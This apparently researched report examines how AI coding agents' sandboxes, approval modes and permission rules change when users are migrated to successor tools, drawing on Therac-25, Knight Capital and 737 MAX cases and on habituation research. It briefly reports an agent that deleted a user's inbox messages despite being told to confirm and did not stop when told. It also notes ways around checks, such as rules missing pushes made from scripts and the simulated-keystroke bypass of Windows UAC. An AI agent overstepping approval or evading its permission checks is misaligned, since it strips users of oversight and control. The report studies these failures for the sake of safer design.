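# Safety Defaults and User Expectations When AI Tools Are Replaced by Successors

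## What changes when users are moved to a successor AI tool

Vendors of AI agents regularly retire a product, or change it in place, and move its users to a successor that stops for approval at different points. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A coding agent reads and edits a software project's files, runs terminal commands and fetches material from the internet. A computer-using agent clicks and types in a browser or on a desktop. Both run in a loop. After the user states a task, the model proposes a step, the surrounding program (the "harness") runs or refuses it, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. At some steps the harness shows a confirmation prompt, where the user approves or refuses the action before the agent takes it.

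A forced migration is a move to a successor tool, version or default that the vendor starts and the user cannot refuse, or can refuse only by giving something up. The new tool has its own autonomy default, which is what the agent may do without asking if the user has changed no settings. Migration matters for oversight because people judge permission prompts partly by habit, and moving to a new tool takes away some of their familiarity with the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that their permission decisions depended partly on this familiarity, as well as on the risk of the action and its fit with the task.

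### The four layers

Four things decide whether an agent's action goes ahead and whether a person sees it first.

- The sandbox is a technical limit on the files, commands and network the agent can reach. (In some products the user can approve a single command to run outside it.)
- The approval mode is a named setting that decides when the agent must stop and ask.
- Permission rules are stored instructions to allow, deny or ask about a class of actions.
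- The model has its own tendency to ask, which comes from its training and instructions. No setting enforces it.

Vendors distinguish between the first two in similar ways. In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for the coding agent Codex, the sandbox limits what Codex can technically do and the approval policy sets when it must ask. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the same distinction by asking "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?", and add that the permission rules of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cover a bit of both.

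The command `git push` shows how the layers work together. Git keeps the history of a software project, and a push sends the changes recorded on one machine to a shared copy. Developers push many times a day, and each push delivers their work to colleagues and sometimes to automatic deployment systems. A force push also overwrites the shared history.

The first change is the model, which may push code as soon as it is finished or ask the user first. A user can influence this by writing "don't push" in the conversation, but that instruction is weak protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

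If the model does attempt the push, the harness looks for a matching rule. Anthropic documents that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Docker documents that its own agent checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. Suppose a user has stored one rule that allows all Git commands and another that requires asking before `git push`. Claude Code asks before pushing, but Docker Agent, given equivalent rules, reaches the allow rule first and pushes without asking. These tools differ in their permission semantics, meaning how they interpret their rules and modes, including what those match, which rule takes precedence and how far they reach.

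When no rule determines whether Claude Code can push, the approval mode does. Manual mode prompts the user before a push. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions and approves or blocks them in place of the user. According to Anthropic, this reviewer by default allows ordinary pushes to the repository the user is working in, including to its main branch, but blocks force pushes and pushes that would send secrets out of the repository. Ask and deny rules for `git push` still apply. Auto mode also affects the fourth layer, because it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

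The sandbox acts last, when the command runs. In Codex's standard preset, it blocks the network access that a push needs, so Codex has to ask the user. (It also makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, which blocks the commit that precedes a push.) Codex asks here only because of the sandbox. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) points out that when a user switches to full access but leaves the approval policy at `on-request`, leaving the sandbox and using the network no longer trigger a prompt. The push then goes out without the user being asked, unless a stored rule catches it.

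One layer of protection also cannot simply replace another. A guide from the University of Vermont explains that Claude Code can reach files through its built-in file tools or through shell commands, and warns that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Similarly, Claude Code's rules match a command as written, so a rule about `git push` can miss a push made from inside a script. A sandbox without network access would block the push in either case.

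### Published classifications of permission interfaces

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. They sorted the mechanisms into five categories and counted how many of the 21 systems shipped each:

| Category | What the user does | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and boundary configuration | Sets the folders, interfaces and networks the agent may use | 16 |
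| Runtime approval | Approves or rejects single actions | 15 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules in advance | 14 |
| Trust and data labelling | Marks which data sources to trust | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing; software checks each action against the original request | 0 |

The top three rows correspond closely to the sandbox, the approval mode and the permission rules. No row covers the model's own tendency to ask. Instructions in plain-language project files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, count as policy in this scheme, though Wang and colleagues concede that only the model's compliance enforces them.

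The zero for intent anchoring is out of date. Wang and colleagues took it as a sign that production teams had found human participation more reliable than any automated check. But Anthropic had released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and its reviewer now blocks actions that escalate beyond the user's request. This check at least closely resembles intent anchoring, and it has since become a default.

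Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, classify the stages a permission passes through. The user specifies a policy by picking from a menu, writing structured rules or describing it in plain language. The system derives an internal policy from that input, either exactly or through a model's interpretation. Fixed code, a model acting as a guardrail, or the user answering prompts then enforces the policy at run time. They applied this scheme to 21 proposed systems and walked through five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

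This second scheme is more useful for migrations because it shows how a setting can keep its name but change its effect. Michael and Roesner found that under the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting, a model sometimes approved an action without the user being told; in one test, the chatbot created an email draft this way. Codex had a comparable reviewer, but it was an explicit setting that was off by default. A user moving between the two could choose the same-sounding option in both and have a model approve an action in Claude that they would have to approve themselves in Codex. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking, although the ordinary chat mode had to ask.

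Yan reduces the field to three ways of deciding: a person approves each action, a model reviews each action, or the user writes standing rules. These categories overlap in practice. In Yan's experiment, 35 of the participants wrote standing rules, one for each of four kinds of consequence, and 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which prompts the user to decide.

### Kinds of forced migration

Migrations differ in how much choice they leave.

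The harshest way to move users is to shut down the old tool and name a successor. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, the terminal agent Gemini CLI stopped serving individual, AI Pro and AI Ultra accounts on 18 June 2026, and Google directed those users to its Antigravity products. Standard and Enterprise subscribers kept the old tool. AWS is giving its users more notice. Its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* sets 30 April 2027 as the end date for the Q Developer plugins for code editors and names Kiro as the replacement.

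With an automatic update, the successor arrives through the old tool's own update channel. Amazon Q's command-line tool became Kiro CLI this way in November 2025. The code editor Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Jungco, 2026) reports that users keep their editor, agent sessions and subscriptions, while the name they tag in Slack or GitHub changes on 7 December. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Grok Build also retains Cursor's harness. Since the harness normally issues the approval prompts, there is some reason to expect little change for Cursor's users. The change may be larger for people who already used Grok Build's terminal tool. The tool keeps its name, but *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that it now runs on a further developed version of Cursor's agent foundation.

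A vendor can also keep a tool but remove one of its options. Codex had an approval policy called `untrusted`, under which it ran known-safe read commands automatically and asked before running anything that could change state. OpenAI removed the policy in version 0.149.0. If a configuration still names it, Codex stops the session with an error instead of falling back to a looser setting. The user notices the change immediately but cannot restore the old policy.

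Changing a default is milder than removing the old behaviour, because users can restore it with one setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had set another default. Anthropic has since extended this to every plan. Whether such a change counts as forced depends on how hard it is to refuse. Someone who reads the notice can refuse by adding a line to a settings file. In a terminal, though, the notice appears only once, and a user who misses it has had no real chance to refuse.

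The last kind replaces the model behind the same interface. The sandbox, mode and rules stay the same, and only the fourth layer changes. On 29 May 2026 AWS withdrew Opus 4.6 from Q Developer Pro. It kept Opus 4.5 and the other existing models there and reserved the newer Opus 4.7 for Kiro. Anyone who had settled on Opus 4.6 had to get used to another model's behavior or change tools.

| Date | Case | Kind |
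|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon Q CLI to Kiro CLI | Automatic update |
| 18 June 2026 | Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI | Shutdown with a named successor, for consumer accounts |
| 14 August 2026 | Claude Code starts in auto mode | Changed default, reversible |
| 20 August 2026 | Codex retires the `untrusted` policy | Removed option |
| 30 November 2026 | Cursor to Grok Build | Automatic update, largely a change of name |

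### Widening and narrowing

"Looser" and "stricter" are poor words for these changes, since one migration can be both. Sets are more exact. Let $A_{old}$ be the actions that the old tool runs without asking, and $A_{new}$ the actions that the successor runs without asking. Then

$$\text{widening} = A_{new} \setminus A_{old}, \qquad \text{narrowing} = A_{old} \setminus A_{new}.$$

Widening covers actions that needed approval or were blocked before the migration and run without approval after it. Narrowing covers actions that ran without approval before and now need it or are blocked. Both count only what the sandbox, the mode and the rules require. A model that happens to request approval more often does not narrow anything, because the tool would have let it proceed.

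The change of default in Claude Code is one example. A user might have worked in Manual mode with the sandbox off and stored an allow rule for every command that begins with `python`. Auto mode suspends allow rules that broad because they would let almost any code skip the reviewer.

| Action | Manual mode, with the Python rule | Auto mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Runs | Runs | Unchanged |
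| Edit a file in the project | Asks | Runs | Widening |
| `git push` to the project's own repository | Asks | Runs | Widening |
| Run a Python script that uploads customer data to an outside server | Runs | Reviewer blocks | Narrowing |
| Force push | Asks | Reviewer blocks | In neither set |

Here $A_{old}$ contains the file read and the Python upload, and $A_{new}$ contains the file read, the edit and the ordinary push. The widening is therefore two actions, the edit and the ordinary push, and the narrowing is one, the upload. These counts don't show which tool is safer, because the upload is probably the most harmful of the three. The definition also misses a change in how the force push is handled. Neither tool ran it without asking, so it appears in neither difference, but a person used to decide whether to allow it and now a model does.

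The result also depends on the user's settings. Without the Python rule, Manual mode would have prompted the user before the upload, and there would be no narrowing in this example. For a user who switched from `bypassPermissions`, a mode that skips nearly all checks, by accepting Anthropic's one-time offer, almost every change would be a narrowing. Anthropic put the share of interactive sessions that started in `bypassPermissions` at 25%.

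The sets also need to describe actions in enough detail. A single entry for "git push" would hide the difference between the third and fifth rows, and auto mode's reviewer judges a push to a branch named `production` separately. Even with detailed entries, an automated reviewer can approve an action on one occasion and block it on another. Blocking the upload in the fourth row is the documented default, but the reviewer will sometimes miss it. Membership in $A_{new}$ is therefore a probability, which takes repeated trials to estimate.

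## Earlier software migrations that lost a safeguard

Replacing a tool with one that checks less, or checks differently, is an older problem than AI agents. Three cases are well documented because they ended in deaths or a very large loss. The maker of the Therac-25 radiation machine reused old software but left out hardware that had guarded against the software's faults. The trading firm Knight Capital kept using a stored setting but changed its meaning. Boeing moved pilots to a new version of a familiar aircraft without telling most of them about a function that could push the nose down by itself. These cases were chosen for their consequences, so they don't show how often migrations go wrong, but investigators traced each in enough detail to show how the safeguard failed.

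### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 were computer-controlled versions of machines that could also run without a computer. Their software added convenience, and the hardware kept its own safety devices. On the Therac-20, these included independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks, which physically keep a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware, using software checks for much of what it had done.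 AECL's engineers adapted the Therac-25's software from the Therac-6 program and borrowed routines from the Therac-20.

The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 shared a fault. The operator selected X-ray or electron mode when typing the treatment into a terminal. If she filled in the screen and then quickly changed the mode, one routine could position the equipment for the new mode while another kept the beam settings for the old one, and no check compared the two. X-ray mode needs a beam current about 100 times greater than electron mode, so a mismatch could be lethal.

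The same fault blew fuses on the Therac-20. Leveson and Turner describe the experience of Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago. His machine sometimes shut down three times a week when a new class of students began using it, then ran for months without trouble. After hearing about the Therac-25 accidents, he traced the shutdowns to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on each time, so the fault had looked like a minor electrical problem.

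AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem. It assigned the event "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four in a billion without justifying the number.

The machine's on-screen messages made matters worse. On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The terminal displayed "beam ready". When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. The dose monitor showed 6 units of the 202 she had requested. The clinic's only explanation of Malfunction 54 was that it was a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The operator pressed P, for "proceed", as she normally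 did after a pause.

The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose came. Later simulations estimated his exposure at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single treatment. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died from the overdose.

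The P key worked much like a confirmation prompt, and operators had good reason to stop thinking about it. One radiation therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, nearly all of them harmless as far as anyone could tell. An operator in one of the accidents had been told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. In Hamilton, Ontario, a patient was overdosed after the operator pressed P repeatedly while the display read "no dose". Canada's radiation regulator then asked AECL to make such faults end the treatment, which would have removed the option to proceed. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three, which left operators with the same decision and no more information than before.

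AECL also told hospitals that its repairs after Hamilton had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns that December, the staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that assurance, the hospital's physicist recalled. AECL did not add hardware safeguards against software errors until the 1987 recall. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in newer systems.

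A coding agent can lose a safeguard in the same way. Its permission rules may let through harmful actions that a sandbox then blocks. If the user moves the same rules to a successor without that sandbox, those actions may no longer be blocked, even though the rules haven't changed.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router, SMARS, sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

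SMARS took each customer's "parent" order and sent out one or more "child" orders to fill it. It also contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The move left Power Peg with no working way to stop, but nobody found out because nothing called the function.

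In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. It planned to delete its old Power Peg code and reuse the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated it. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one of them missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. Setting the flag to "yes" would therefore still activate Power Peg on that server, instead of the new retail code.

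From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails naming SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending child orders continuously, producing 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. At one point they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but they left the flag on incoming orders. Those servers still held the old code, so the flagged orders started Power Peg on them as well.

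Senior staff at Knight watched large positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm's monitoring tool didn't display the limit or raise an alert, and the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight lost more than $460 million and, according to the SEC (2013), agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also faulted Knight for giving its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

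Agent settings could fail in a similar way because teams often share them in a project file. If a vendor gave an old mode name a new meaning, colleagues on different versions would get different behavior from the same line. A developer who returned to the old version after a bad update could also have it misread settings written for the new one. OpenAI avoided this problem by making Codex reject the retired `untrusted` setting.

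### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX succeeded the 737 NG, which many of its pilots already flew. The MAX had larger engines that tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked. It operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

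Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in both MAX crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

Boeing wanted to make the move from the 737 NG to the 737 MAX cheap for airlines, which meant avoiding simulator training. In 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) eventually approved computer-based training that it estimated would take about two hours.

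In 2014 Boeing gave Southwest a presentation with two slides about MCAS, but the information did not reach Southwest's pilots. On 30 March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. A few hours later its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the flight crew manual. He argued that the system was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The committee found no evidence either way on whether he knew about the redesign, so he may have been describing the version Boeing had just replaced.

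Boeing assumed that pilots could handle an MCAS malfunction without knowing its cause, which would have made leaving MCAS out of the manual matter less. It expected them to notice the stabilizer moving and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting its electrical power. Boeing's own tests should have raised doubts, because although a typical reaction took about four seconds, one of its test pilots needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". The NTSB also found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer but did not simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement, so they left out the other alarms such a sensor sets off. The accident crews had to deal with a shaking control column and with warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

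The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots faced the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told them to use the switches that cut power to the stabilizer. But the captain did not record their use in the maintenance log, and the next day's crew had neither that experience nor a manual that mentioned MCAS.

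The missing documentation was one of several causes. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesia's final investigation listed nine contributing factors, and the House committee counted at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor. Disclosure alone might not have saved the second aircraft. Pilots learned about MCAS after the first crash, and flight data indicate that the Ethiopian crew cut the stabilizer's power. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the power appears to have been back on when MCAS last activated. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

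The Southwest presentation has a parallel in companies that use AI agents, where a vendor may tell an administrator about a new automatic function without the information reaching the developer who has to respond to it.

### Permission prompts in Windows and Android

Changes to everyday permission prompts do not lead to accident inquiries, but Microsoft and academic researchers have measured how people respond to them.

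Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which asks for the user's approval before a program makes changes that require administrator rights. In a 2008 post on its *Engineering Windows 7* blog, Microsoft reported that users approved about nine out of ten of these prompts. In its laboratory tests, only 13% of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared. Microsoft worried that people were approving out of habit.

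Prompts had already become less common by then. The share of Vista sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33% with the first service pack. Microsoft attributed much of this to software developers, who had changed their programs to need administrator rights less often. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because new computers produce more prompts than ones that have been in use for a while. Users lose little oversight when developers make these changes, because the programs no longer do what required a prompt.

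Windows 7, released in 2009, loosened User Account Control (UAC) by letting many of Windows' own components gain administrator rights by default, without asking, when the user changed a system setting. Other programs still had to ask. During the public test of Windows 7, the bloggers Long Zheng and Rafael Rivera showed that a script could turn UAC off by simulating keystrokes, because the page for changing UAC's settings was itself exempt from prompting. Microsoft had meant the exemption for the user's own actions, but it covered any program that could imitate the user. Before release, Microsoft added a prompt for changing the UAC level. The same problem arises with any agent that can edit the file holding its own permissions.

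Android added a safeguard in version 6.0, released in 2015. Before then, users saw a list of an app's permissions at installation and had to accept all of them or give up the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) reports an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly.

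From Android 6.0, apps built for the new system had to request sensitive permissions one at a time while running, and users could refuse one and keep the app. *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (Bonné et al., 2017) followed 157 users for six weeks. They accepted 84% of requests. Refusals ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone, and a main reason for either answer was whether the user expected the app to need the permission. The two studies used different people and measures, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the new design. Still, the refusals suggest that users distinguished between requests, which the old all-or-nothing list gave them little chance to do.

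This stricter system had exceptions. Apps built for older versions of Android could keep the install-time list, so two apps on the same phone could request permissions in different ways. Android 6.0 also granted ordinary internet access automatically, with no switch to revoke it, so users could control an app's access to the microphone and camera but not whether it could send data out.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

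The comparison is strongest for the conventional software around the model. An agent's harness, rule parser, sandbox and updater can all contain old code that nobody has retested, or settings that two versions interpret differently. The remedies the SEC named for Knight apply here almost unchanged, including having a second person check an installation and retesting old code after part of it is moved. The comparison also holds fairly well for users. A developer who sees a long shell command and an "approve" button may know as little about the consequences as the operator who saw "Malfunction 54".

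The comparison with earlier software is weaker for AI models, because their behavior can vary between identical runs. The fault in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine looked random at first, and engineers at its manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce it. Once a hospital physicist in Tyler, Texas, worked out that typing speed mattered, he could produce the error at will. Investigators of an AI agent's failure may never find a sequence that reproduces it every time. This unpredictability can also help, since a model sometimes declines a harmful action that every rule permits. Power Peg, the obsolete trading code that Knight Capital accidentally reactivated in 2012, could not have done this.

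Agents also have the advantage that people can undo much of what they do. Nobody could take back a radiation dose, and Knight had to absorb the losses on its trades. A developer can usually restore an edited file if Git holds an earlier version, and can reverse an ordinary push with another commit. These methods do not help with an email the agent has sent, customer data it has uploaded, or a database it has deleted without a backup. Even a push is hard to reverse fully if it triggered an automatic deployment that customers are already using.

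Undoing an action also requires someone to notice it, and a tool that prompts less often gives the user fewer chances to notice. For file edits, a readable record of changes may protect the user better than another prompt, as long as someone reads it before the work continues. For irreversible actions, the check has to come before the agent acts.

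## What users expect from prompts and modes they already know

Most people who supervise an agent don't watch it constantly. They look up when it stops to ask, so what they see depends largely on when they believe it will ask. A mental model is a user's working belief about what a tool will do and when it will ask. Users form it mostly through experience with one tool, and it can be accurate for that tool but wrong for its successor.

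A developer who has spent a year in Claude Code's Manual mode may wrongly assume that a new tool will also ask before editing files.

1. She learns when the old tool asks. It has asked before every edit.
2. She stops checking in between. As long as no prompt appears, no file has changed, so she answers email while the agent reads code.
3. She moves to the new tool, which looks much the same, with a text box, a running list of steps and an occasional prompt.
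4. She reads silence as safety. Ten quiet minutes used to mean that the agent was still reading. Now it may have rewritten thirty files.

She is no more careless than before, but the same behavior now protects her less.

Tools differ enough for this to happen easily. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the defaults of six coding agents:

| Tool | Edits inside the project | Access outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
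|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex CLI | Runs | Asks to read, blocks writes | On, but offers to rerun failed commands outside it |
| OpenCode | Runs | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Runs | Runs | On, but offers to rerun failed commands outside it |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Blocks | Off unless the user turns it on |

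The Claude Code row matches Manual mode, which is no longer the default. Only Gemini CLI and Copilot have the same entries in all three columns. A Gemini CLI user who switched to Cursor with these defaults would no longer be prompted before edits inside the project or blocked from files outside it. The first two columns cover only the tools' built-in file functions, not shell commands.

### Losing track of the mode

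In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did. In the interviews, however, almost half of the practitioners described partial understanding or none. They best understood what they could inspect, such as changed files and logs. Some were unsure how the agent decided when to request permission, and a migration may change how it does so.

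Airline pilots had a similar gap in the 1990s, and Sarter and Woods examined it in two studies of the flight management system, the computer that can steer an airliner along a programmed route. They first collected pilots' accounts of problems and watched pilots train for the move from conventional to computerized cockpits. They then put 20 experienced pilots in a simulator and planted events in the flight to test what the pilots knew about the system and whether they could tell what it was doing. The pilots handled standard situations well, but in unusual ones they had trouble following the system's status, and they still had gaps in their knowledge despite long experience flying for airlines. Sarter and Woods partly blamed displays that made the system's behavior hard to see. Pilots also tended to stick to a few familiar methods that usually worked, so they had little reason to learn the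 others.

Such gaps can lead to a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the user believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that this requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that treats the same input differently in different modes. "Clean up the old test files" is a reasonable instruction to an agent that will request approval for each deletion. It is a mode error if the agent deletes without asking, because the user was counting on the prompts to settle which files she meant.

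The NASA paper *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to three difficulties, all of which have counterparts in coding agents. A user can misidentify the mode, for instance by assuming that a session started in Manual mode when the default has changed. She can know the mode but misunderstand it, perhaps by expecting auto mode to ask before an ordinary push. Or she can fail to predict what the system will do next. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so oversight can change without the user choosing it.

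Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* later reviewed twenty years of this research and listed poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main causes of mode errors. None of these studies tested AI agents. But the pilots in the simulator lost track of the system despite professional training on it, while a developer whose tool changes overnight may get only a single notice.

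### Old habits on a new tool

Negative transfer occurs when a skill learned on one device makes a person perform worse on another. In *Interface changes causing accidents. An empirical study of negative transfer*, Besnard argues that experts inevitably reuse old actions on a new device because it saves mental effort. They accept an imperfect fit between the old method and the new problem, which usually works but occasionally causes an accident. On this account, skill offers no protection, because experts have more habits to carry over than beginners.

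Users can easily grant permissions by mistake when a new tool's permission prompt arranges its answers differently from the old one. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt for a long shell script that edits a file outside the project. One of the answers is "Yes, and don't ask again for `sed -i`", where `sed -i` is a command that changes files in place. If a developer's old tool put "No" in that position, she might choose this answer out of habit, which would approve the edit and also let the agent run later `sed -i` commands without asking her.

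Mistakes of this kind probably fade with practice, at least when the result is visible. Someone who presses the wrong key and sees the wrong result learns quickly. A wrong belief about when the tool prompts for approval is harder to correct, because nothing appears on screen when a prompt is missing. The developer in the opening example could keep her old belief for months if the edits the agent made without asking for approval happened to be good.

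Interference can also make people who alternate between two similar interfaces worse at the one they learned first. This matters for a developer who uses the successor at work and still has the old tool at home.

Users who resist a migration may avoid one risk but accept another. *The cognitive costs of upgrades* reviews several studies in which users disliked upgrades because the interface had changed, and warns that people who put off upgrading can expose themselves to security risks.

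### Reading less with practice

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. With confirmation prompts, it leads to approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as they answer more prompts. Users of coding agents see plenty of these prompts, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

The best long-run data come from code review, where a person decides whether to accept an agent's finished changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written submissions on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on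 specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about all code.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, mainly because people who approved more also commented less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The study can't rule this out, because it has no measure of code quality and all four of the agents it analyzed separately received updates during 2025. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of people reviewing AI-written code, gives habituation partial support, reporting a behavioral sign of it but not the expected decline in the reviewers' language. The approval rate in that study changed steadily, without abrupt shifts, so reviewers might not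 notice the change in themselves.

The evidence on how people handle permission prompts is mostly self-reported. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the real share is likely higher because few people like to admit this. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

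Anthropic's usage data show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. The same users' 39% rejection rate for the plans Claude presents before starting work is more informative. Plans are written to be read, whereas Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in commercial tools show a raw command on a single line, so some of the apparent fatigue may be due to a lack of information. Repetition also matters. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

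A migration could briefly reverse the habit. In the same practitioner survey, 63.6% said they check a request more closely when it is unexpected, and a new tool's prompts look unfamiliar for a while. But if the successor asks about fewer actions, the user may read every remaining prompt carefully and still never check the actions that no longer trigger one.

### Staying with the default

People often keep a product's default settings, a tendency known as the default effect. The default level of autonomy therefore matters most for users who never open the settings, and a change to it reaches those users first, as it did when Claude Code switched to auto mode.

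Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the fullest usage figures, covering the period when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Anthropic notes that part of this rise may come from users gradually changing a default that never suited them.

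These numbers don't isolate the effect of the default. Someone who still approves actions by hand after 750 sessions may prefer to, or may never have changed the setting. A clean test would assign the default at random. Other figures from Anthropic suggest that many users change a default that irritates them. By June 2026, 62% had at some point used the mode that skips nearly all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

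Users are probably quicker to undo a change that adds permission prompts than one that removes them. Too many prompts remind a user of the setting dozens of times a day and give her a reason to change it, while too few give no such reminder. If few users switch back after a vendor removes prompts, the vendor cannot take that as proof that the rest prefer the new setting.

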